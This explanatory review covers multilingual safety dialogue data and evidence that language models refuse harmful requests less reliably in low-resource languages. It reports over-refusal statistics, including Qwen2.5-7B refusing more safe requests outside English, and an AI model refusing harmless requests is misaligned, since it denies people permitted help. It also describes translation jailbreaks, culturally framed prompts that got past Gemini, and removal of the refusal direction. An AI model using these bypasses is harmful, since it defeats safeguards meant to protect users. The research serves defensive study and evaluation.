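# Language gaps in synthetic refusal and safety dialogue data

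## What safety dialogue data is and why most of it is English

A large language model gets most of its abilities from learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, but that training alone does not make it reliably refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore also train it on safety dialogue data, which consists of user requests and model replies, in pairs or longer exchanges, that teach the model when and how to refuse, help or redirect. Much of this data is now synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it, with or without human editing. Most safety dialogue data is in English, and many models refuse less reliably in other languages, especially those with little text online.

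A record in safety dialogue data contains a user's request, a label for the harm category and a preferred reply. For example, if a user asks for a cruel poem to embarrass a classmate, the label is harassment, and the preferred reply declines to mock the classmate and offers help with writing about the quarrel. Some records also contain a rejected reply, such as the poem itself, as an example of what the model should avoid. When a preferred reply contains a refusal, it usually opens with it and then gives a reason, according to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which draws on 256 examples from a widely used safety-tuning set.

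Two measures track whether the training worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely, including plain questions from ordinary users as well as deliberate attacks. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one, as when a gardener asks what kills slugs. Over-refusal is the less reliable measure because people disagree about what is harmless. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had safety experts check prompts in 11 languages that the experts spoke natively or fluently. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones.

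### From a list of harms to a finished dataset

Builders usually start from a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories they use to generate and label data. For the open model K2, the developers expanded an existing taxonomy from 60 categories to more than 120, partly to cover content that is harmful only in certain cultures or contexts. Six annotators then wrote about 1,200 requests to fit the list (*LLM360 K2*, 2025). To produce more than a few thousand requests, builders generally use a model to write them.

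In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages. They started with 14 crime categories and 10 styles of phrasing. They gave a generator model a category, a specific activity and a style, and collected over 100,000 candidate requests per language.

RefusEU then filtered the requests with two judge models, Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) and PolyGuard. A judge model is a language model or classifier that labels prompts or replies as safe, unsafe or refused. A request was kept only if both judges labelled it unsafe and it was in the right language. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then wrote the refusals that serve as preferred replies, and a copy of that model with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the rejected replies. Both judges had to label the refusal safe,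 and at least one had to label the rejected reply unsafe.

A little over 4,000 pairs per language remained. The team audited 1,200 samples by hand and found that every preferred reply was a safe and valid refusal, a strong result for an automated pipeline. But RefusEU keeps only unsafe requests and always prefers a refusal, so a model can't learn from it when to help. Neuwinger's team addresses this by generating a harmless request with nearly the same wording for each harmful one.

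English also influences safety data through the judge models that label it. PolyGuard covers 17 languages and Qwen3Guard, a newer judge, covers 119, but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that the multilingual data behind such models relies substantially on machine-translated English safety data. Even a request originally written in Polish can therefore be labelled by a classifier trained largely on data translated from English.

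### What training does with the records

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights so that each successive word of the preferred reply becomes more probable given the request. It does not require a rejected reply.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both replies. For a request *x* with preferred reply *y*⁺ and rejected reply *y*⁻, training reduces the loss

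−log σ( β [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

where π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of its starting point, σ is the logistic function, and β sets how closely the model must stay to that copy. Put plainly, the preferred reply has to gain ground on the rejected one, and DPO achieves this without the separate reward model that some older methods need.

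Developers can also mix safety dialogues into pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns its languages from raw text. The model then trains on refusals while it is still learning the language, and in principle later fine-tuning can build on what it learned from them.

Language models learn many languages in pretraining, but the safety fine-tuning that follows has focused on English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) identifies this mismatch as the source of weaker safety in other languages. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the shortage of non-English safety data worse because it requires two replies to every request in every language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, lists a lack of native-language preference data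 among the causes of weak safety outside English.

### What counts as a low-resource language

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, but researchers disagree about how little. In this field, they most often judge by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to pretrain most large models. In the 2021 figures that *Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (2025) reproduces, English made up 46.3% of the archive, and Russian came second with 6.0%.

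Deng and colleagues sorted languages into three tiers by their share of this archive and picked three from each tier for their test set, MultiJail. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the same thresholds to a longer list of languages.

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in MultiJail, 2023 | Examples from the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese | Russian, German, Vietnamese, Indonesian |
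| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai | Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Bengali |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | Swahili, Javanese, Tamil, Urdu |

Bengali moved up a tier between the two lists, but the 2026 paper still classifies it as low-resource when describing MultiJail. Results for "low-resource languages" from 2023 and 2026 may therefore describe different groups of languages.

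The tiers are a proxy for how much text in a language a model has probably been trained on. They don't account for the number of speakers (Bengali has between 230 and 285 million native speakers, depending on the source) or the quality of the text. Web text in smaller languages is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not language at all, according to *Lost in Translation* (2023), and the clean text often comes from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary proceedings. A model trained on a good deal of scripture and parliamentary debate in a language may have seen very little of how people insult or threaten each other in it. *Lost in Translation* also uses different tiers, with English alone in the first, Arabic in the second, and Vietnamese and Indonesian in the third.

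A language can be low-resource in ways other than lacking text. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) distinguish data scarcity, which Common Crawl shares do capture, from evaluation scarcity (no one has built a safety test for the language) and institutional scarcity (there are no research groups or annotators to build one). A language can have a reasonable amount of text but still lack safety tests and people to build them. Some studies use the term "low-resource" even more loosely. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani apply it to Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, in contrast to the six larger languages in their set, although all of these are much better resourced than Javanese.

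### How English the supply is

The standard count comes from *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English. Ten were only in Chinese, and five were each in a single other language (Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French). The remaining 16 combined English with other languages. One of them covers 106 languages by automatic translation from English, and the other 143 datasets together cover 31 languages.

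The 113 figure mostly doesn't describe training data, though people often cite it as if it did. The builders of 112 of the 144 datasets meant them for testing models, and only six datasets consist of good example conversations made for training. The review also left out anything the public cannot download, which presumably includes most of what the large developers train on. The review is good evidence about what an outside team can reuse.

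Safety research papers also focus mostly on English. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers published at Association for Computational Linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024. Even Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. The gap between English and non-English work widened from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. The tenfold gap for Mandarin is stronger evidence than this widening, because the field was growing fast and the difference in absolute numbers would have increased even if the non-English share had held steady. The team found papers by searching abstracts for "safe" and "safety", so it could have missed relevant work that uses neither word, such as some papers on hate speech.

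The non-English data is unevenly spread across languages too. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 multilingual safety papers and found 111 languages among their datasets. It used a scheme that groups languages into six classes by their raw text, labelled data and language technology. Of the datasets, 89.7% included a language from the best-supplied class, and 7.7% included one from the class with virtually no usable data.

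The best public statement on what developers do in private comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several of the largest AI developers. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (July 2026), the Forum wrote that safety training "rarely occurs" in languages other than English, and that where it does, it stays within a handful of high-resource languages. It also wrote that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The claim about training deserves some weight because the Forum's members do this training themselves, but the brief gives no figures or citation for it and is mainly about testing for weapons and cyber risks.

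### Why builders keep starting from English

Hiring people to produce safety data is expensive. For MultiJail, Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 English prompts into nine languages, and a separate group of native speakers checked a sample against a target pass rate of over 97%. This produced 2,835 translated requests but no model replies. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for such sensitive material as costly and too slow to keep up with model releases. The work also means reading and writing about abuse for hours at a time, and the Frontier Model Forum lists annotator wellbeing among the considerations. For the gravest risks, the Forum wants graders who combine native fluency with expertise in fields such as biology or chemistry, and in many languages there are probably few such people.

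Cost alone cannot explain why most safety dialogue data is in English. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed, seven focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general-ability benchmarks they used for comparison. They chose those ten as examples of good method, so the contrast is larger than a random sample would give. Still, the nine show that research groups can organise native speakers of these languages for ordinary reading or reasoning tasks.

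Having a model write the data avoids the hiring problem, but a model with good safety training tends to refuse to write or translate harmful requests, even when the purpose is to make other models safer. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided these refusals by having the model work on harmless templates with the dangerous words removed. The problem also varies by language. When Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested generators with 500 requests per language, their 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced prompts more readily in English than in languages such as Polish, and a smaller Mistral model was the better source of unsafe questions.

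Hiring speakers is expensive and generator models can refuse to write new prompts, so the easy course is to reuse existing English ones. Reuse is becoming the norm. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in 2024 drew partly or wholly on older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. The K2 developers added existing English collections to their handwritten requests. MultiJail's 315 prompts came from two English sources, OpenAI's GPT-4 report and a set released by Anthropic. Neuwinger and colleagues expanded 2,500 English prompts into 1.8 million validated ones in 44 languages, and another 200 into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They also substitute local names and groups where these fit, but they have no template for a harm unlike any in the original English prompts.

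Safety dialogue datasets don't have to start in English. The RefusEU team took its example categories, styles and generation prompts from earlier Polish work and translated them into the other languages, including English. Even in this case, the 14 crime categories followed Llama Guard's taxonomy.

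## Measuring how much weaker refusals are outside English

The belief that models refuse less reliably outside English rests largely on two tests from 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 answered under 1% of harmful requests in English and 53% in Zulu, and that it answered 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports that among Deng and colleagues' MultiJail prompts, those in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages.

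Reviews still treat the pattern as settled. In August 2026, Lemofouet and colleagues described consistent findings that safety is weaker in languages with fewer resources. They compared the 79% with a ceiling of 15% for high-resource languages, although the 79% pools four languages and the 15% applies to each language separately. GPT-4 had a large gap by any measure. Whether newer models have one is less clear and depends a good deal on how a study counts its results.

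### Which requests go into the rate

An October 2026 study of ten models in 79 languages took the requests that each model answered safely in English and measured how many got an unsafe answer in another language. Its mean bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. These differ from attack success rates (ASRs), which are calculated over all requests, including those the model answered unsafely in English.

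Suppose a model is given 100 harmful requests and answers 95 of them safely in English. In language X, it answers 30 of those 95 unsafely, so the bypass rate is 30/95, or 31.6%. The raw ASR in language X covers all 100 requests, including the five the model answered unsafely in English. If it also answers four of those five unsafely in X, the raw ASR is 34%. The two figures are close here because the model answered so few requests unsafely in English.

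Now add a second model that is much worse in English.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 95 | 60 |
| Of those, unsafe in language X | 30 | 18 |
| Unsafe in English | 5 | 40 |
| Of those, unsafe in language X | 4 | 32 |
| Bypass rate in language X | 30/95 = 31.6% | 18/60 = 30.0% |
| Raw ASR in language X | 34% | 50% |

Model B has the lower bypass rate, yet it gives 16 more unsafe answers in language X. The bypass rate excludes the 40 requests that model B failed in English, which are probably the hardest for it, so model B is scored on an easier set than model A. This explains how nine of the ten models in the October study could change rank when the conditioning changed. Each change gives every model a different set of requests, and a model with many English failures loses more of them than a model with few. Comparing the models only on requests that all ten answered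 safely in English would provide a common test, but most of its items would be easy.

The bypass rate also counts only requests that a model answers safely in English and unsafely in language X. It leaves out the reverse case, so it can never show that a model is safer outside English. It can even show a gap where none exists. For example, a model that fails at random on one request in ten in every language has a raw ASR of 10% in both English and language X, yet its bypass rate is still 10%. A simple control would be to ask every question twice in English and count how often an unsafe answer follows a safe one. Only the excess over that rate can be attributed to language.

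The October study's ranking of languages is even harder to use, because it partly reflects how well the translator handled each language. Some translations were degenerate (broken text), and a garbled request might get past the model's refusals or might no longer contain anything harmful to answer.

Welo Data, an AI data vendor, has described a study of the same size, which may be the same work. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* reports that it covered ten models, 79 languages and 210,000 pairs of model and prompt. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) sorts the models into four clusters. From English to low-resource languages, the unsafe rate rises by 20 to 25 percentage points in the most vulnerable cluster and by about 15 in a moderate one. The clusters show how much the models differ, which an overall average would hide. But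 Welo Data sells multilingual data and so benefits from a large gap, and neither account is a full paper.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A raw ASR of 34% in Swahili could come from a weak model, a hard set of requests, general trouble with Swahili, or a few requests that the model mishandles only in Swahili. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, separates these causes with item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answer sheets. Here the models are the pupils and the harmful prompts are the questions.

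In simplified form, the probability that model *j* gives a safe reply to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ( θ*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ* − γ*_L* − τ*_iL* )

where σ, the logistic function again, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's robustness, and it stays the same whatever language the request comes in. β is the hardness of the prompt, since some requests draw unsafe replies from most models in any language. γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt. The last term, τ, is the gap specific to one prompt in one language, after the other three have accounted for what they can. Both γ and τ are zero in English, which makes English the yardstick.

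In an invented example, a model has a robustness of 3 and a prompt has a hardness of 1. In English the difference is 2, and the model replies safely 88% of the time. If language X adds a general difficulty of 0.2, the rate falls to 86%. If this particular prompt also has a τ of 1.5 in language X, the rate falls to 57%. A raw ASR for language X would average this prompt with all the others, so it would not show where the failures came from.

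The method works only because many models answer the same prompts in the same languages. When most of them do unusually badly on one prompt in Thai, but not on other Thai prompts or on the same prompt in English, the method attributes the difficulty to τ for that prompt-language pair. Zhang and colleagues fitted a somewhat more complex version of the formula above. It lets prompts differ in how sharply they separate robust models from weak ones, and it adds a term for each model in each language, so that one model can be unusually poor at Swahili.

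They fitted it to 1.9 million replies from 61 configurations (a model together with its settings) in five families of closed models. The prompts were MultiJail's, in all ten languages. That is about ten replies for each combination of configuration, prompt and language, which matters because a model may refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Replies in low-resource languages were also more uncertain than those in high-resource ones, so a study with a single reply per prompt would have more noise in the low-resource languages, where it expects to find weaker refusals.

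In the August 2026 revision of the paper, 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which is hard to reconcile with the consistent decline that Lemofouet and colleagues describe. One possible explanation is that the MultiJail prompts work best in English because English speakers wrote them. Zhang and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the reversal also appeared on XSafety, whose makers used Google Translate where MultiJail used native speakers. The XSafety result rules out a quirk of MultiJail's translators, but by itself it doesn't rule out that both kinds of translation weaken a request. The direction of the gap also varied by model family, which may mean that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently, but the paper doesn't explain the mechanism.

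The low-resource effect still appears at the level of single prompts. Even after accounting for the general language effect, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more often on prompts about physical harms, such as theft and weapons, than on prompts about abstract ones, such as discrimination. These estimates are fairly stable, since the τ values from separate fits to two halves of the data correlated at 0.90.

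Language alone barely predicts whether these closed models will reply safely. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting safety and scored each by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe reply gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The average safety rate of the language scored 0.531, while the full item response model scored 0.940, or 0.888 without τ. Predicting whether a reply will be safe therefore requires knowing the specific request, not just that it is in Bengali.

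This helps people who build safety dialogue data by turning a vague instruction ("add more Swahili") into a list of prompts to work on in each language. The list should carry over to new models reasonably well. For a held-out model family, a simple table of how often each prompt had failed in each language predicted replies slightly better than the full model did (0.863 against 0.834).

### How much of the gap is mistranslation

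A large τ may simply be the result of a bad translation. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts in MultiJail on a five-point scale. The raters judged 40 translations poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, which together make up 11% of the prompts.

Some translation errors change the request entirely. In one prompt, a phrase for starting a car without its key was translated as warming up the car. Answering such a prompt is not a safety failure, and refusing it is over-refusal. The team found six severe mistranslations among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance.

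Across the whole dataset, though, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. The correlation is around −0.10 when software scores the translations and −0.01 when native speakers do. The paper also reports a mean τ of 0.58 for badly translated prompts and 0.13 for well translated ones. Bad translations are rare, so they can push individual prompts to the top of the list while barely affecting the correlation across hundreds of prompts. Cleaning up the translations would therefore change MultiJail's averages very little, but a builder who works from the list of worst prompts needs to check the wording of each one first.

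Even an accurate translation can change how a request reads. The native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that had the top translation rating but an extreme τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or to an American racial slur. In five of those 12, the request read as less threatening, less specific or different in tone in the other language, though every word was translated correctly. The sample is small, and the paper treats such mismatches only as a plausible contributor.

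The English originals also include prompts that aren't clearly harmful. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 MultiJail prompts as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. A model that refuses this question is scored as safe even though it had no need to refuse. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between this ambiguity and τ, so it doesn't explain the language gap, but it makes any raw refusal rate on MultiJail hard to interpret.

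### When a model fails to understand the request

A worse problem with raw rates is that a harmless reply need not be a refusal. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, reproduces English song lyrics on request, which counts as a copyright failure. It doesn't do so in Yoruba, because it can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Its lower ASR in Yoruba would look like better behaviour, so the study left the copyright prompts out of its comparison.

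*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models that consult web pages before answering could summarise, in English, the harmful goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but between 10.0% and 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. Their mean rate of harmful answers also fell, from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across those four languages.

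That is an improvement of nearly 12 points if read as an ASR. The study then sorted the non-harmful answers by type. In English, 70.1% were refusals and 23.8% were failed answers. In the six other languages, refusals made up 23.3% to 60.8% and failed answers 37.5% to 71.2%. The models looked safer partly because they no longer understood what the user wanted. The comprehension test and the sorting used separate outputs, so the link between them is an association, but it's hard to think of a better explanation.

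In the larger, closed models, refusals remained the most common kind of non-harmful answer in every language, at 65.6% to 92.2%. Incomprehension is therefore a doubtful explanation for the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found, since their 61 configurations were also all closed models. For small open models, however, a lower ASR in a low-resource language is not good evidence of safety without a check of this kind. Judge models also introduce errors. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, their agreement with human raters was 80% in Swahili but below 60% in Yoruba and Igbo.

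### A test in four West African languages

Most of these studies translate English prompts, but Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote prompts from scratch in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Igala is a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, and no major language-technology benchmark covers it. Faruna tested only one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 14 requests in each language, each paired with an English request that had the same harmful aim. The model refused about 90% of the time in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

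The drop is steep, but the requests differ in framing as well as language. The English requests are blunt, while the others pursue the same aim through culturally familiar framing, such as folklore or historical drama. Such framing can lower refusal rates in any language. Faruna acknowledges that it does so in English and argues that language is still the dominant factor, but gives no separate refusal rate for English requests with the same framing. Without that figure, nobody can tell how much of the 35-point drop in Yoruba is due to the language.

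The scoring also makes the gap look larger. The classifier searches each reply for English phrases such as "I can't" and also counts any reply under 20 words as a refusal. If Gemini politely declines in three sentences of Igala, the classifier will probably record compliance. Faruna lists this as a limitation. It is serious because the error occurs only when the model replies in the speaker's language, as a speaker would want.

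With only 14 requests per language, the gap of 20 percentage points between Yoruba and Igala is a difference of about three requests. This is weak evidence for Faruna's claim that refusal weakens as a language's digital footprint shrinks.

Faruna also proposes a summary measure, Refusal Centroid Drift, defined as

RCD(*L*) = 1 − *R_L* / *R_EN*

where *R_L* is the refusal rate in language *L* and *R_EN* the rate in English. It is meant to give the share of English refusals that a model loses in the other language. For Igala the formula yields 1 − 35/90, or 0.61. The paper reports 0.55, which is what one gets by subtracting 35% from 90%, and its other values follow the same subtraction. The order of the languages stays the same, but anyone who compares these scores with another study's should recalculate them. The name also promises more than the measure can deliver. A "centroid" would be a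 point in the model's internal activations, and the benchmark looks only at replies.

The evidence does support the narrower claim that these failures happen with requests a local user might plausibly write. Faruna documents four cases, one in each language, where Gemini 2.5 Flash refused the English request but complied with its counterpart in that language. Measuring how often this happens would require giving the model the framed requests in English as well, and having speakers of each language label the replies.

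### Which models have a gap

The most convincing design gives a model the same harmful and harmless requests in every language and counts changes in both directions. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) comes close. It tested two small open models in English and 11 other languages on XSTest, a set that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them. For each language, it repeatedly resampled the shared prompts to test whether the difference from English could be due to chance. It also checked whether the models replied in the language of the prompt, which they did at least 94.6% of the time.

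Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, and the drop from English was statistically significant in nine of the 11 languages. Turkish has far more web text than Bengali, so even in a model with a clear gap, the size of the gap doesn't depend simply on how much web text a language has.

The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, refused unsafe requests at much the same rate in every language. However, it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages, a significant rise in each. Measured by ASR alone, Qwen2.5-7B has almost no language gap, but it refuses safe requests at least twice as often outside English. Training data that contains only refusals in those languages could make this worse.

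Several other tests include Llama-3.1-8B, and most also find that its refusals are weaker outside English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, it gave no unsafe replies to 75 English requests, but 35 unsafe replies to the 375 requests made by translating them into five other languages. The results for individual languages are less certain than the total, since the gap in Tagalog is only five replies. The replies were also labelled by a small judge model, without human checks like those in MultiJail.

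Two studies report gaps for a wider range of models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), whose main subject is Korean national security, reran MultiJail on 13 more recent models to see whether the 2023 pattern had faded. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. A positive number in the table means the model gave more unsafe replies in the languages named.

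| Model | Languages | Gap in unsafe rate (points) | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yoruba | +23 | *Red-Teaming* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +17.4 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nigerian Pidgin | +15 | *Red-Teaming* |
| Qwen3 32B | Nigerian Pidgin | +15 | *Red-Teaming* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nigerian Pidgin | +12 | *Red-Teaming* |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +9.4 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
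| Mistral Large 3 | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +8.8 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +2.8 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
| Gemma 2 9B | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +0.7 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bengali, Swahili, Javanese | +0.04 | *ROK-FORTRESS* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Nigerian Pidgin | −1 | *Red-Teaming* |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | −7 | *Red-Teaming* |

The two halves of the table use different prompts and languages, so a 15 in one isn't comparable with a 9 in the other. A low ASR may only mean that the model didn't understand the language, and *Red-Teaming* warns against reading the negative figures as safety without a comprehension check. Gemma 2 9B is a small model, so its near-zero gap is somewhat suspect for the same reason.

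Among open models, the evidence for a gap is strong for Llama-3.1-8B and reasonable for several others. The gap also extends beyond low-resource languages. Wu and Brandao, in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, found that most of the small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models they tested did worse in Italian than in English. But not every model shows the gap. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo, Gemma and Apertus models failed 2.4 to 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on the English originals, while their Llama model failed most often in English.

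Refusals in closed models are not consistently weaker outside English. GPT-4 had a large gap in 2023, and GPT-4o mini had one in Yoruba. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, had almost none on MultiJail, and over a third of the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested were weaker in English. MultiJail has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on its prompts or similar ones. If they did, a small gap on MultiJail would be weaker evidence of a small gap on unpublished requests.

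A joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute provides a partial check with new material. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it used more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and human annotators, rather than the judge model, made the final decision on what counted as a refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports a general trend of weaker safeguards against jailbreaking outside English. Results were worst in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, where only about half of the replies from at least one of the two models were acceptable, although Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single harm category, so a team that wants to know whether its own model needs Kiswahili safety data will have to test that model.

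## Finding out why a refusal fails in another language

When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili that it would refuse in English, the reply alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose a user asks for a letter that will scare a neighbour into moving out. The model may not understand the request and write something friendly or garbled about neighbours. It may understand the request but treat it as harmless. Or it may detect that the letter is more harmful than an ordinary one, but too weakly to trigger a refusal.

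These faults need different training data. A model that can't interpret Swahili needs more ordinary Swahili text and instructions before safety dialogues can help much, and training it on refusals at that stage might teach it to refuse anything that looks like Swahili. A model that fails to detect the harm needs many harmful requests in Swahili, along with harmless ones in similar wording so it can learn the difference. A model that detects the harm too weakly might need much less data, perhaps a few dozen requests of each kind, to adjust its refusal threshold. A developer who misidentifies the fault could pay for thousands of translated refusals without fixing it.

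Counting unsafe replies doesn't show whether a model failed to recognise the instruction, failed to recognise its harm, or recognised both and still didn't refuse. The prompt-specific gap in the item response model, τ, only shows which prompts fail in which language. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) suggests that the amount of a language in pretraining could affect recognition, while the amount in safety fine-tuning could affect whether the model then refuses. Testing this directly would require a breakdown of the training data by language, which developers seldom publish, so most of the evidence comes from comprehension checks and the internal activations of small open models.

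### Checking that the model understands

The most direct check is to have the model restate the request in English, as *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* did. When the study's four small open models had to answer in Chinese or Hindi, only 40.0% of the audited non-harmful replies were genuine refusals. Another 51.5% cited trouble with the language or were generic, confused or incoherent. Chinese and Hindi have far more text online than Igbo, so the check is worth running on better-resourced languages too.

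The labels need to distinguish these cases. *AfriGuard* (2026), which covers refusal in African languages, scores each reply separately for safety and for language quality. A reply that avoids harmful information only because it is incoherent or off topic gets a low safety score. Replies that score low on both are the useful ones for diagnosis, because adding refusals to the training data probably won't help a model that can't follow the request.

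Outsiders can't examine a closed model's activations, but they can compare how it treats harmful and harmless requests in the same language. *Disentangling Language Effects* let four closed models open a web page that the user had linked. The models opened the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the share rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. Because only the share for harmful requests changed, the result points to a safety problem rather than a general change in how the models use the tool. But opening a linked page takes very little understanding, so this comparison can't replace the comprehension check.

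### The refusal direction

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in space. If harmful prompts tend to land in one region and harmless prompts in another, the arrow from the middle of the harmless group to the middle of the harmful group is the refusal direction. At a given layer and position in the prompt, it is

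*r* = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

where μ is the average of the activations over a set of prompts. To score a new prompt *x* with activations *h*(*x*), researchers measure how far it lies along this direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *r* / |*r*|

For example, suppose a model has only two activations, and harmless prompts average (1, 2) while harmful ones average (5, 2). The refusal direction is (4, 0), so only the first number affects the score. A new prompt at (4, 7) scores 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1.

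A direction that separates the two groups might still have nothing to do with refusing. To test this, researchers add the direction to a model's activations or remove it. Adding it makes refusals more common and removing it makes them less common, which is good evidence that the direction plays a part in refusal. This test requires access to the model's internals.

The direction doesn't cleanly separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. It is the difference between two sets of prompts, and if the model refuses most of one set, the sets may differ both in whether it recognises harm and in whether it decides to refuse. Some papers call the same quantity a harmfulness direction.

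### How far the direction carries over

The refusal direction was already well established in English when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it in other languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They built PolyRefuse by translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages with Google Translate. The English direction affected refusal in the other languages almost as strongly as in English. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai also affected refusal in other languages, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

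This suggests that a model which refuses reliably in several languages uses much the same internal signal in all of them. Safety data in one language may therefore help in another, although only training experiments can show whether it does.

Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, was the exception. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

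Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to harmful and harmless prompts lying too close together for the model to tell them apart. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher when prompts sit close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, English scored 0.50, German 0.22 and Yoruba 0.32. By this measure, Yoruba is better separated than German, yet Llama complied with only 3.5% of harmful prompts in German. They attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group. That may be right, but it also means the silhouette score is a poor guide to which languages will fail.

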